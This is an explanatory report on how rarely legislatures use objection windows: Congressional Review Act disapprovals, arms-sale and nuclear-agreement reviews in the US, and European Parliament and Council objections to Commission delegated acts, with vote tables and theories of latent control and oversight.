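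## How often does the US Congress block rules, arms sales and nuclear agreements?

Governments let the IMO change technical annexes because they cannot ratify every amendment one by one. The US Congress leaves rule-making to federal agencies for much the same reason. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, nearly all agency rules stand unless Congress objects in time. Agencies issued more than 109,000 rules between 1996 and March 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*. Congress had overturned 43 by the end of April 2026.

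### How Congress objects to a rule

Before a rule can take effect, the federal agency issuing it must send it to both chambers of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists three exceptions: rules that apply only to particular parties, rules about an agency's own management or staff, and internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. "Major" rules, such as those likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, generally cannot take effect for 60 days, so that Congress has time to review them. Other rules can take effect sooner, so Congress sometimes cancels a rule already in force.

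*August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning* (2026), a Congressional Research Service note for members of Congress, sets out the timetable that starts once Congress has received the rule and the agency has published it. Members have 60 calendar days, leaving out long recesses, to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. After 20 days, 30 senators can sign a petition to take the resolution away from a committee that has not acted on it. For 60 days on which the Senate sits, a simple majority can bring the resolution to a final vote. This fast track matters because opponents can usually hold up an ordinary bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate.

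If the House also passes the resolution, and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto, the rule has no force. The agency also may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorises it. Courts have not settled how much this ban covers. One federal appeals court has read it narrowly, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, but the ban could still deter a cautious agency from returning to the subject. By contrast, a NATO committee can circulate a new draft after an objection.

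The Act also gives Congress more time to review rules that arrive late in the year. If Congress adjourns for the year before either chamber has had 60 working days with a rule, the review period starts again in the next session, as if the agency had submitted the rule on that session's 15th working day. This stops an administration from escaping review by waiting until Congress is about to leave. The restart has a larger effect when the presidency changes hands. At the end of Joe Biden's term, it covered rules submitted from 16 August 2024 onwards, so a new Congress and a new president could review rules from the old administration's last months.

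### What the president's signature does to the blocking threshold

Congress used to have easier ways to object. Many laws gave it a "legislative veto", which let one chamber, or both together, cancel an official's decision without involving the president. One of these laws let either chamber overrule immigration officials who had suspended a deportation. The House used it against Jagdish Chadha, a former student who had overstayed his visa, and he went to court.

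In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled in Chadha's favour. It reasoned that the House's vote had changed his legal rights and was therefore legislation, which the constitution requires to pass both chambers and go to the president.

The case also undermined the procedure for blocking arms sales, though it did not concern weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022), Congress had been able since 1974 to stop a sale by majority votes in both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1986 Congress amended the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Congressional Review Act, passed ten years later, also requires a joint resolution.

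If every member votes, a one-house veto takes 51 senators or 218 representatives. A joint resolution takes a majority in both chambers and the president's approval, or 67 senators and 290 representatives without it. A president with the support of 34 senators can therefore prevent Congress from blocking any rule or sale. He has a strong reason to do so, since his appointees normally wrote the rule and his administration proposed the sale.

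### Forty-three rules in thirty years

GAO's list of enacted resolutions shows when presidents have given that agreement.

| Signed | President | Rules overturned | Administration that issued them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | George W. Bush | 1 | Clinton |
| 2017–2018 | Trump | 16 | Obama (15), Trump (1) |
| 2021 | Biden | 3 | Trump |
| 2025 | Trump | 22 | Biden |
| January–April 2026 | Trump | 1 | Biden |

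Of the 43 rules, 42 came from an administration of the other party. The exception, a 2017 rule on arbitration clauses in financial contracts, came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent agency that an Obama appointee still ran in Trump's first year. The president's party controlled both chambers of Congress in all 43 cases.

By the end of March 2025, Congress had overturned 22 of the 109,000 or more rules issued since 1996, or about one in 5,000. By April 2026, the total had reached 43. Even if agencies had issued no more rules after March 2025, that would be only about one in 2,500.

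Most objections fail before they reach the president. By March 2025, members of Congress had introduced more than 500 resolutions, and fewer than one in twenty had become law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counted resolutions from 1996 to 2022. In the busiest of those years, 2017, members introduced 67 and Congress enacted 15.

Some objections won majorities in both chambers but still failed because the president vetoed them. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 17 such vetoes, five by Obama, one by Trump and 11 by Biden. Congress overrode none of them. Trump's 2020 veto preserved his own education department's rule on cancelling the debts of defrauded students.

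If majorities in both chambers had been enough, the 17 vetoed resolutions would have raised the total from 43 to 60. Sixty is probably an overestimate, because some members may vote differently when they expect a veto. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) reports that some of the resolutions Biden vetoed had passed with help from moderate Democrats or from members wary of his agenda before difficult elections. Such a member could vote against an unpopular rule while expecting the veto to keep it in place.

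Democrats have tried and failed to use the Act against Trump's rules in his second term. In June 2026 the Senate voted down a resolution by Senator Sheldon Whitehouse to overturn the repeal of a mercury rule (Davidson, 2026, *Senate upholds Trump’s mercury rule repeal*). If both chambers had passed the resolution, it would have gone to Trump for his signature.

Even a change of president leaves most rules in place. *The Regulatory Review* counts more than 100 major rules that the Biden administration issued during its last renewed review period without a court-ordered deadline, of which Congress overturned only two. The article credits the White House office that reviews regulations, which pushed the administration's priorities through before August 2024 and weighed the risk of disapproval before releasing later rules. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the article, ran that office, so he is partly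 praising his own work. But the article also quotes prominent Republicans as acknowledging "a low number of consequential regulations" for Congress to overturn.

Outside groups had less control over timing. Agencies issued five of the rules that Congress overturned in 2025 because campaigners had sued over missed deadlines and won court orders that forced the agencies to act late in Biden's term. The campaigners may find those rules hard to replace because of the ban on similar ones.

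### Were they rules at all?

Until 2025, Congress had mostly used the Act on rules that agencies had recently submitted. That year it also overturned nine decisions that the Biden administration had never submitted because the administration did not consider them rules.

Three of these were waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards than federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had granted one in 2023 and two in January 2025. It treated each waiver as a decision on a single state's request, which the Act would not cover, and GAO agreed in 2023. Trump's EPA sent all three to Congress anyway. GAO repeated its view, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on Senate procedure, also concluded that the waivers were not rules. The Senate still used the fast track, and Trump signed all three resolutions in June 2025.

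The other six decisions were land plans by the Bureau of Land Management, which decides where companies may mine or drill on much of the federal land in the West. This time GAO sided with the Republicans who had asked for its opinion, finding that the plans were rules. The Senate counted its fast-track period from the date of GAO's opinion, which allowed Congress to overturn a plan from as far back as 2022.

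Supporters of the wider use see it as a matter of accountability. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group that has lobbied for it since 2017, told Brugger that agencies should submit such decisions to Congress so that elected representatives answer for them. Pete Stauber, the Republican sponsor of a later resolution on mining, said the Biden administration "didn't do it the proper way" when it failed to submit its decision. Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate's environment committee, expected cases like the California waivers to be "very, very rare".

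Critics think the Act now has no clear limits. Whitehouse warned that "every executive action ever taken" could count as a rule. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform said that a creative majority could use the Act to "basically nullify the filibuster", the Senate practice that lets a minority hold up ordinary bills. *The Regulatory Review* argues that the waiver resolutions broke the law. It also points out that Congress can use the Act against decisions dating back to 1996 if agencies never submitted them.

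Both sides rely on GAO selectively. Republicans ignored its opinion on the waivers but used its opinions on the land plans. *Effort to Repeal Grand Staircase-Escalante Management Plan Fails in Congress*, from the environmental group NRDC, dismisses the land opinions as "non-binding" support for a novel theory, while other critics cite GAO as an authority on the waivers.

The critics have the better case on the waivers. The EPA's usual practice, GAO and the parliamentarian all supported the view that waivers are not rules under the Act, although a waiver can have effects beyond California because other states may copy California's standards. The land plans are harder to classify. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Utah Delegation Moves to Overturn Biden-Era Grand Staircase-Escalante Land-Use Rule* stresses that a plan has binding effects on future land use, which fits the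 Act's definition of a rule reasonably well. But the bureau had long held that its plans were not rules, and other land agencies had not submitted theirs to Congress either.

This casts doubt on the plans that Congress has left alone. If they are rules, agencies had to submit them to Congress before they could take effect, so some may never have been valid. Brown (2026) reports in *Oregon lawsuit could upend federal management of public lands* that a court case could invalidate federal plans for millions of acres on this reading. *The Regulatory Review* also describes a risk to existing oil and gas leases, which the resolutions' supporters presumably want to keep.

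The review period starts only when Congress receives a decision, so an agency cannot avoid review by withholding it. But an unsubmitted decision stays open to challenge indefinitely, and a later administration that dislikes it can submit it so that Congress can overturn it. People who have relied on the decision for years get no warning that its review period has not begun.

Congress has kept using the Act this way. In April 2026 it overturned a 2023 order that had closed land near Minnesota's Boundary Waters wilderness to new mining. Senators first set aside an objection that the resolution did not qualify for the fast track, then passed it 50 to 49, according to the bill tracker Legilist.

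An attempt on the plan for Utah's Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument failed because time ran out. GAO had found in January 2026 that the plan was a rule, and two Utah Republicans introduced resolutions in March. By June, one of them, Senator Mike Lee, said that Congress could no longer use the Act against it, according to Yachnin (2026), in *Congress out of time to roll back Biden-era monument plans*. Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency at the time, so even a united government can miss its own deadline. (One Republican leader had told Brugger that members in tight races might be wary of such votes in an election year.)

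In December 2026 Congress voted to overturn federal approvals for two more Californian rules, on emissions from ships at berth and from harbour craft (gCaptain's *Congress Votes to Roll Back California’s Controversial Ship and Harbor Craft Emissions* (2026)). The Senate passed the resolution on ships by 51 votes to 46, with two Republicans voting against it (Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026)). Governor Gavin Newsom of California said that a federal court had already found it unlawful for the administration to submit the approvals to Congress (Newsroom America's *Newsom Blasts Senate Republicans Over Vote to Overturn California Port Air Rules* (2026)). Such a ruling may not help California much if the president signs, because an enacted resolution is a law in its own right.

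### Arms sales

For most large arms sales to foreign governments, the president must notify Congress 30 calendar days before concluding the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) gives the main thresholds as $14 million for major defence equipment and $50 million for other defence articles or services. Sales to NATO members and a few other close allies have a 15-day period and higher thresholds. The sale can go ahead unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval.

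The Research Service's 2022 fact sheet lists 274 resolutions against arms sales and related deals between 1975 and March 2022. Of these, 172 were concurrent resolutions, the older kind that didn't need the president's signature, and 102 were joint resolutions. Only six, all joint resolutions, passed both chambers.

| Year | Deal | Votes to disapprove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Arms for Jordan | Senate 97–1, House by voice vote | Became law; sale postponed |
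| 1986 | Arms for Saudi Arabia | Senate 73–22, House by voice vote | Vetoed; Senate override failed 66–34 |
| 1989 | Fighter aircraft project with Japan | House 241–168, Senate by voice vote | Vetoed; Senate override failed 66–34 |
| 2019 | Three deals involving Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates | Senate 51–45 or 53–45; House 238–190 or 237–190 | Vetoed; Senate overrides failed 45–40, 45–39 and 46–41 |

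Congress has never blocked a proposed sale with a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the fact sheet. The 1985 resolution came closest, since it led President Reagan to postpone the sale to Jordan until at least early 1986. In both 1986 and 1989, 34 senators voted to uphold a veto, the minimum needed with all 100 voting. Both resolutions would have stopped the deals under the pre-*Chadha* rule if members had voted the same way.

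Congress also stopped no arms sales under the old rule, which did not require the president's signature. The signature requirement alone therefore does not explain why Congress fails to stop them. None of the 172 concurrent resolutions passed both chambers. The closest attempt was in 1981, over radar aircraft and other equipment for Saudi Arabia. The House voted 301 to 111 to disapprove, but the resolution failed in the Senate, 48 to 52.

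These totals are a poor guide to how many sales Congress seriously considered stopping. In September 1976, for example, senators introduced more than 30 resolutions on a single day, several of them about the same country. The contrast between none and six has several possible explanations. Members may have been more willing to vote against a sale once they expected the president to save it. Presidents may also have been more careful to avoid defeat when majorities in Congress could block a sale. The sales themselves differed too, and we can't tell from the voting record which explanation is right.

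A president can also bypass the objection window. In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency, which waived the notice period for 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Senators introduced 22 resolutions to block them. The Senate passed all 22, but the House took up only three, which it passed and Trump vetoed.

The administration used the same power in March 2026, during the war with Iran, for more than $23 billion in sales to the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Jordan. According to The Standing's *State Department declares wartime emergency to bypass Congress* (2026), Congress was still reviewing some of the 11 packages, and the administration had never formally submitted others. An emergency can justify a shorter notice period, but here the official who wants the deal also decides whether one exists.

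Congress has had more influence through informal "holds" on arms sales. Administrations usually tell the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees about large sales before giving formal notice, and have tended to wait if one of them objects. A hold has no legal force, but it takes only one leader, while a resolution needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. *Eroding What’s Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight*, published by the Stimson Center, a research institute that favours stronger oversight, reports that Trump defied holds twice in 2025, once over a package for Israel. A count of formal resolutions leaves out both the sales that holds delayed and the holds that presidents ignored.

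### Nuclear agreements

The United States must have an agreement with another country before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to it. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets conditions for these agreements, including guarantees against military use. Congress has 90 days to review each one, 30 for consultation and 60 for formal consideration. These are days of "continuous session", which exclude longer recesses, so the review can take much more than three months.

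If an agreement meets all the conditions, it takes effect at the end of this period unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. Congress has never enacted one, and no president has vetoed one. As with arms sales, however, not every agreement has gone through smoothly. President George W. Bush withdrew an agreement with Russia in 2008, after Russia's war with Georgia. Barack Obama resubmitted it in 2010, and it took effect in 2011.

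The law switches to affirmative consent if the president exempts an agreement from one of the conditions. The agreement then takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution of approval. The 2008 agreement with India needed such a resolution because India had nuclear weapons and did not accept international inspection of all its nuclear facilities. Congress approved the agreement that October.

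Requiring Congress to approve an agreement moves the burden from the agreement's opponents to the president. With every senator voting, opponents of an ordinary agreement need 67 votes in the Senate and two thirds of the House to block it over a president's veto. If the agreement needs approval, 51 senators can defeat it on their own, and it also fails if Congress never votes.

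## How often do the European Parliament and Council object to delegated acts?

The European Parliament blocked only 16 of the roughly 1,700 delegated acts it received between December 2009 and July 2024, although either Parliament or the Council can block an act alone and no president can veto the objection. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber of Congress could not use a similar power to cancel an official's decision.

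### What the Commission may decide

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a law authorise the European Commission, the EU's executive, to supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of that law. Parliament and the Council must settle the essential elements themselves, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. For example, the EU's renewable energy directive sets clean energy targets, and the Commission decides by delegated act which biofuel crops carry a high risk of driving deforestation. Fuels made from those crops will stop counting towards the targets.

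A law can attach two conditions to the delegation. The first is an objection window, whose length the law sets. The second lets either Parliament or the Council revoke the delegation, which ends the Commission's power to make further acts under that law but normally leaves existing acts in force. To object or revoke, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority.

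The objection window usually lasts two months. Under *Directive 2010/35/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which covers gas cylinders and similar equipment, the window starts when the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council of a delegated act, and either can extend it by two months. If neither objects in time, the act enters into force on the date stated in it. Other laws set different periods, such as one month for a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering, or three months for the rules of an alert system for dangerous products.

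Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act on any grounds. The older "regulatory procedure with scrutiny", which first gave Parliament a veto over some Commission measures in 2006, allowed objections on only three legal grounds. Kaeding (2017), in *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking*, describes how the Lisbon Treaty dropped that restriction for delegated acts in 2009 and put Parliament on a virtually equal footing with the Council. Parliament can now block an act simply because it dislikes the policy, but it can't amend the act, only accept or reject it as a whole.

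### Why staying away helps the Commission

Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, not just a majority of those voting, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting against the objection.

In February 2022 Parliament objected to an act on the periods during which some operators' applications for support from the EU's fisheries fund would be inadmissible (European Commission, 2022). The vote was 368 to 297, with 33 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament objects to delegated regulation* (2022). The objection needed 353 votes, a majority of Parliament's 705 seats at the time. If 16 supporters had missed the vote, the objection would have failed despite leading 352 to 297.

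The US Senate has no such rule for resolutions of disapproval. In April 2026 it passed one on mining near the Boundary Waters by 50 votes to 49. The European rule would have required 51 votes, a majority of all 100 seats.

Parliament now has 720 seats, which raises the threshold for an objection to 361 votes. That threshold applied to three more recent votes. Two were on a 2025 act that changed the money-laundering list. One motion to object failed by 264 votes to 369, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2025), and HowTheyVote.eu records that another failed by 218 to 431. The third vote, in July 2026, was on biofuels made from soy, and the objection passed by 388 to 248, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2026).

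| Act | For objecting | Against | Abstained | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries fund, 2022 | 368 | 297 | 33 | 353 | Blocked |
| Money-laundering list, 2025, first motion | 264 | 369 | 55 | 361 | Objection failed |
| Money-laundering list, 2025, second motion | 218 | 431 | 35 | 361 | Objection failed |
| Soy biofuels, 2026 | 388 | 248 | 24 | 361 | Blocked |

The side with more votes won all four times, so requiring a majority of all members did not change any of the results. The requirement could still matter before a vote, if members who expect to fall short of 361 votes decide not to propose an objection.

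### Parliament's record

Kaeding, a professor of European politics, examined the 545 delegated acts that the Commission submitted between December 2009 and April 2017. Members of Parliament considered objecting to 33 of them, or 6 per cent. Sixteen of those attempts failed in committee, including ten on agricultural matters, and another 11 failed in the full Parliament.

Parliament blocked the remaining six acts, about 1.1 per cent of the total. Kaeding gives the share as less than 1 per cent, but six out of 545 is slightly more. The six acts concerned the definition of engineered nanomaterials, cadmium in lighting and displays, alcohol of agricultural origin, cereal-based baby food, packaged investment products, and the list of countries with weak money-laundering controls.

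The Council blocked two acts in the same period, one on the satellite navigation system Galileo and one on the format for reporting research spending. Kaeding had predicted that the Council would use its veto more often than Parliament, because governments can organise a majority more easily than hundreds of members from many parties. Instead, Parliament blocked six acts, though the difference is too small to prove much.

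Of the 33 proposed objections, 17 reached the full Parliament, and six of those passed. No one in Parliament formally tried to stop the other 512 acts. Any explanation of why Parliament blocks so few acts therefore has to deal mainly with those that never came to a vote, including any that the Commission changed beforehand to avoid one.

Parliament has since published a longer count in its activity report for 2019 to 2024, which it offers on its website under the European Parliament's *All you need to know about the ordinary legislative procedure*. The report, the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, gives the number of delegated acts received as 166 in the term that ended in 2014, 646 in the next and 901 in the last. That makes 1,713, of which Parliament blocked 16, or about 0.9 per cent. (The report's yearly figures add up to 1,750 instead,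 which gives the same rate after rounding.)

Subtracting Kaeding's figures from these totals leaves ten objections to about 1,170 acts after April 2017, or just under 0.9 per cent. So Parliament did not object noticeably more often as it gained experience, even though the Commission was sending it far more acts. In the 2019–2024 term, Parliament adopted 415 ordinary laws with the Council and received more than twice as many delegated acts.

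During that term the full Parliament also voted down 15 objections. Adding the 11 that Kaeding counted gives 26 defeated objections since 2009, against 16 successful ones. The true number of defeats is probably higher, because neither source covers failed votes between April 2017 and July 2019.

The objection rate of 0.9 per cent is more than 20 times the rate at which Congress has overturned agency rules. European legislators aren't necessarily 20 times as watchful, because the American total includes many minor rules and Congress usually needs the president's signature to overturn one.

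The two other kinds of Commission measure in the activity report are closer comparisons. Parliament still receives some measures under the older procedure, which allows objections on only three grounds, because many laws have not been updated. In the 2019–2024 term it received 359 of them and objected to nine, or 2.5 per cent. That rate is much higher than the rate for delegated acts, which suggests that narrow grounds are not what keeps objections down. But nine cases are few, and the two procedures cover different laws, so a few unpopular measures could explain the gap.

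The Commission also makes "implementing acts", which set uniform conditions for applying EU law. Parliament can object that such an act exceeds the Commission's powers, but the objection is not binding. Parliament objected 50 times in that term, more than three times the number of delegated acts it had blocked since 2009. These objections need only a majority of the votes cast, and members who support them don't have to take responsibility for blocking an act. They are therefore a better sign of how often Parliament was unhappy than of how often it would have used a veto.

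### Objections since July 2024

Parliament has blocked at least one more delegated act since the activity report's count ended, bringing the total to at least 17. The act, dated 10 April 2026, would have changed the rules on biofuels from crops whose spread risks destroying forests and other carbon-rich land. Fuel from palm oil was already classed as high-risk, and the Commission wanted to add soy, so that by 2030 soy-based biodiesel would no longer count towards the EU's renewable energy targets.

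A crop is classed as high-risk if more than 10 per cent of its expansion is on carbon-rich land. In 2019 the Commission put the figure for soy at 8 per cent, using data from 2008 onwards. Its new calculation used data from 2014 onwards. The European Parliament's *Objection to a delegated act* (2026) argues that existing rules required the Commission to keep 2008 as the starting year, and that soy would most likely have stayed below the limit if it had. The resolution also criticises the calculation for ignoring land where farmers grow soy as a second crop in the same year. It estimates that the EU's biodiesel industry could lose up to €1.3 billion.

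Parliament agreed with much of the act. Its resolution supports phasing out palm oil and correcting flaws in the certification of low-risk fuels, both of which responded to a ruling by a World Trade Organization panel. But the objection blocked those parts along with the part on soy. Parliament could only ask the Commission to submit, "without delay", a revised act that kept the parts it supported.

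The vote largely followed party lines. The centre-right European People's Party voted 159 to 14 in favour of objecting, and no member of the two large groups to its right voted against. Most Social Democrats opposed the objection, as did nearly every Green and Left member who voted. A soy farmer would say Parliament had blocked a bad rule, but someone who shares the Greens' view of soy would say the rule was good. The fisheries objection also divided opinion. Agence Europe reported that the campaign groups Our Fish and Oceana protested because they thought it would allow operators who had committed serious offences to receive public money. Even with a complete list of objections, we could not calculate Parliament's catch rate without some agreement on which acts were bad.

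Other attempts in the current term have failed, including the two on the money-laundering list. In November 2025 Parliament rejected motions from the Left and the Social Democrats against a new definition of prohibited weapons, according to the European Parliament's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2025).

### Objections in the Council

The Council can block a delegated act only if the governments of at least 72 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, object to it, according to europa.ba (2019). With 27 members, that means at least 20 governments, so an act survives if 19 oppose it and the other eight say nothing or are undecided.

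The Council met this threshold at least twice in 2019, after the end of Kaeding's count, so it has blocked at least four acts in all. The first one in 2019 was a list of 23 countries that the Commission considered a money-laundering risk. The Council had only a month to object. Governments were using a silence procedure to establish the Council's position, and Agence Europe's *Member States will officially reject list of non-EU countries at high risk* reported that 27 of the 28 broke silence to oppose the list. Opponents needed 21 governments, whereas a single letter would have been enough at NATO. The Council formally objected on 7 March.

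The second objection took much longer to organise. On 13 March 2019 the Commission submitted an act on systems that let vehicles exchange traffic and safety data with each other and with roadside equipment. The Council of the EU's *COMMISSION DELEGATED REGULATION (EU) …/... of 13.3.2019* (2019) records that officials asked governments to report any objections by 3 April, and only four sent comments. At a meeting on 3 May, there was wide support for calls for more time to get an opinion from the Council's lawyers and study it. On 8 May, five days before the window was due to close, the Council extended it to 13 July.

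By 26 June the opinion had arrived, but only seven governments said they intended to object. Four supported the act, and many others were still studying it. If the window had closed that day, the undecided governments would have let the act through. On 4 July, 21 governments opposed it, exactly the number required, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council confirms objection to delegated act* (2019). The Council made the objection official on 8 July, five days before the window closed.

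Without the extension, the act would almost certainly have entered into force, because the governments were still waiting for a legal opinion they had requested. The extension helped because someone noticed the problem early enough to request it and the governments used the time to settle a specific doubt.

But extending the window requires a simple majority. In 2024 the Commission submitted rules for Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products. "A large number of delegations" opposed them in a meeting on 6 November, three weeks before the window closed, according to the Council of the EU's *COMMISSION DELEGATED REGULATION (EU) …/... of 27.8.2024* (2024). Some also complained that the Commission had not consulted them as promised. The opponents did not reach a qualified majority, and those who wanted to extend the window did not reach a simple majority.

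A count of the Council's objections leaves out opposition that falls short of the required majority. The record can show "no objection" both for an act that most governments dislike and for one that none of them has read. In a 2025 case, the Council of the EU (2025) noted that the majority needed to object "was not reached" and proposed that ministers confirm that they had no intention of objecting. They were to confirm this through an "A" item, which ministers normally approve without discussion at whichever meeting comes next. In this way, agriculture and fisheries ministers confirmed in October 2025 that the Council would not object to a definition of low-carbon hydrogen. Agence Europe's *EU Council does not oppose delegated act on 'low-carbon' hydrogen* (2025) reported that national ambassadors had settled the matter five days earlier.

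### Saying in advance that there will be no objection

Sometimes the Commission wants an act to take effect before the window closes. Many laws allow this if both Parliament and the Council declare that they will not object. Parliament calls its declaration an "early non-objection" and usually makes it by silence too.

The committee responsible for the subject first recommends that Parliament raise no objection. If the committee chairs, meeting as a group, do not object to the recommendation, Parliament's president announces it to the full Parliament. The recommendation then passes unless a political group or at least one twentieth of members (Parliament's "low threshold", currently 36 of 720) objects within 24 hours, in which case it goes to a vote. The European Parliament's *Delegated acts (Rule 111(6))* (2021) gives an example from April 2021, when the health and environment committee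 recommended raising no objection to new rules on changes to the authorisation of medicines.

Thirty-six members can make the full Parliament vote on whether to give up its remaining time to object. This lets a small group draw attention to a delegated act, but not block it. If Parliament votes the recommendation down, the window keeps running, and blocking the act still takes 361 votes. The procedure's weakness is that members have only 24 hours to request the vote, so it helps only those who already know that the act matters to them.

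Parliament made 36 early non-objections, or promises not to object, to delegated acts in the 2019–2024 term, one for every 25 acts it received. That is more than twice the number of objections it had made to delegated acts since 2009. It made five more early non-objections under the older procedure. Of these 41, 15 came from the committee on economic affairs and 15 from the agriculture committee. The total for the previous term was 30.

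Some of the increase came from real emergencies. The activity report mentions Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and says that Parliament used early non-objections for three of nine delegated acts connected with the war. But it also says that the Commission adopted many acts late, which left too little time for the normal window before the rules had to apply.

The report adds that the Commission sometimes asked for an early non-objection when it could have used an urgency procedure already in the law. Under the usual version of that procedure, an act takes effect at once, but Parliament and the Council can still object afterwards. An early non-objection ends Parliament's chance to object. It also makes more work for Parliament, because a recommendation has to pass through the committee, the chairs and the full Parliament under "extreme time constraints".

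This is one institution's complaint about another, and the report gives no figures for late acts or avoidable requests. But if the complaint is justified, a two-month window offers less protection than it appears to, because the Commission can finish an act a few weeks before it has to apply and then ask Parliament to waive the rest of the window.

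## Why are objection windows so rarely used?

Congress has overturned about one agency rule in 2,500, and the European Parliament has blocked about one delegated act in 100. Rates this low have at least five possible explanations. The proposals may be good, so that nobody has a reason to object. Proposers may drop or change whatever they expect to provoke an objection, which is known as *anticipation*. Opponents may find it too much work to assemble the votes, may each wait for somebody else to object, or may never have read the proposal.

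Kaeding and Hardacre (2011), in *The European Parliament and the Future of Comitology after Lisbon*, suggested similar reasons why Parliament had blocked only three of 301 measures between 2008 and July 2010 under the older "regulatory procedure with scrutiny". The procedure was new, many members did not understand it, most measures were technical and uncontroversial, and an absolute majority is hard to reach, they suggested, but they couldn't say how much each reason mattered. Newness now looks like a weak explanation, since Parliament did not object to delegated acts noticeably more often as it gained experience.

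### What a count leaves open

We can't work out the catch rate from the number of objections alone, and for the European Parliament the range of possible rates is wide. If Parliament never blocks a good act, nine objections per 1,000 acts could mean that it caught 90 per cent of 10 bad acts, or 10 per cent of 90.

In general, if a parliament blocks only bad proposals,

objection rate = share of proposals that are bad × catch rate.

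The record gives only the objection rate, and any two percentages that multiply to 0.9 per cent fit it. Even with the same kind of data on 100,000 acts, we would know the objection rate very precisely but not whether the catch rate was 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

Anticipation makes the count even harder to interpret, because officials submit fewer bad proposals when the catch rate is higher. For example, officials might submit 100 bad proposals in every 1,000 if they had no objections to fear, and drop bad ones in proportion to the risk of getting caught. They would then drop 10 of the 100 at a catch rate of 10 per cent, and 90 at a catch rate of 90 per cent.

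| Catch rate | Bad acts submitted | Objections | Bad acts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and the peak would move if officials reacted more or less strongly. But whenever certain detection deters every bad proposal, a parliament that would catch them all will have the same record of no objections as one that never looks. A rise in objections could therefore mean either that members have started reading more carefully or that officials have stopped worrying about them.

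### Control without objections

*A Theory of Political Control and Agency Discretion* (Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast, 1989) models policymaking as a game among legislators, a chief executive and the officials they delegate to. In the simplest version, only the officials act, but the policy they choose depends entirely on what the elected politicians want.

For example, suppose an agency wants to charge a fee of €100. The legislature would prefer €40 and would block anything above €60. The agency would rather have €60 than nothing, so it proposes €60 and nobody objects. The threat of an objection has lowered the fee by €40, but an outsider sees only an agency setting fees and a legislature doing nothing. Kaeding calls this "latent control", a term from Calvert and his colleagues.

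The legislature in this example still doesn't get the fee it prefers, because the agency only has to set a fee the legislature will tolerate. What it will tolerate depends partly on how much trouble it is to object. If legislators would bother to organise a majority only against a fee above €80, the agency can charge €80, and again there will be no objection on record. Officials who anticipate objections are predicting what legislators will do, not judging what would be good for legislators or the public, so a legislature they know to be inattentive has little latent control.

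Kaeding and Stack (2015), in *Legislative Scrutiny?*, applied this reasoning to the EU. They expected few vetoes for two reasons, which they also explain in a summary for the London School of Economics. First, a veto takes a lot of work. Before the deadline, members of Parliament must understand a technical text, persuade a committee and then the full Parliament, and compete for attention with everything else on the agenda. Second, the Commission, whose own democratic legitimacy is weak, would rather negotiate than enter open conflict with elected bodies. Kaeding and Stack therefore argue that a veto right mainly affects informal bargaining, because a member who asks for a change has more influence when Parliament could block the whole act. They point to the US Congress, which rarely used its legislative vetoes in the nearly 50 years it had them.

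The low counts fit this theory, but they would fit equally well if only half of it were true. If objecting takes a lot of effort and the Commission doesn't care what Parliament thinks, there will still be few vetoes, and Parliament will have little influence. The two halves are also in tension, because the harder it is to organise a veto, the less reason the Commission has to fear one. Kaeding answers that the Commission submits acts year after year and doesn't want Parliament to get into the habit of overriding it. That is plausible, though he concedes that this kind of oversight is "notoriously difficult to observe".

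If members don't read most acts, they need another way to learn which ones to worry about. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police patrols", in which legislators search an agency's decisions for problems, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for complaints from the people affected. Where fire alarms work, a legislator who has read nothing isn't necessarily negligent, because she may be sensibly relying on farmers, airlines or consumer groups to call her office about any problems.

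European legislators seem to rely on others to raise the alarm. Kaeding and Hardacre observe that three months is too short for Parliament to do its own in-depth research, while lobbyists who have followed an issue for years arrive with an analysis ready. But only people who know about a proposal, understand it and have some organisation behind them can raise the alarm. Legislators must also respond to it, and Hall and Miler (2008) point out that researchers know much less about when individual legislators choose to step in than about the procedures that let them do so.

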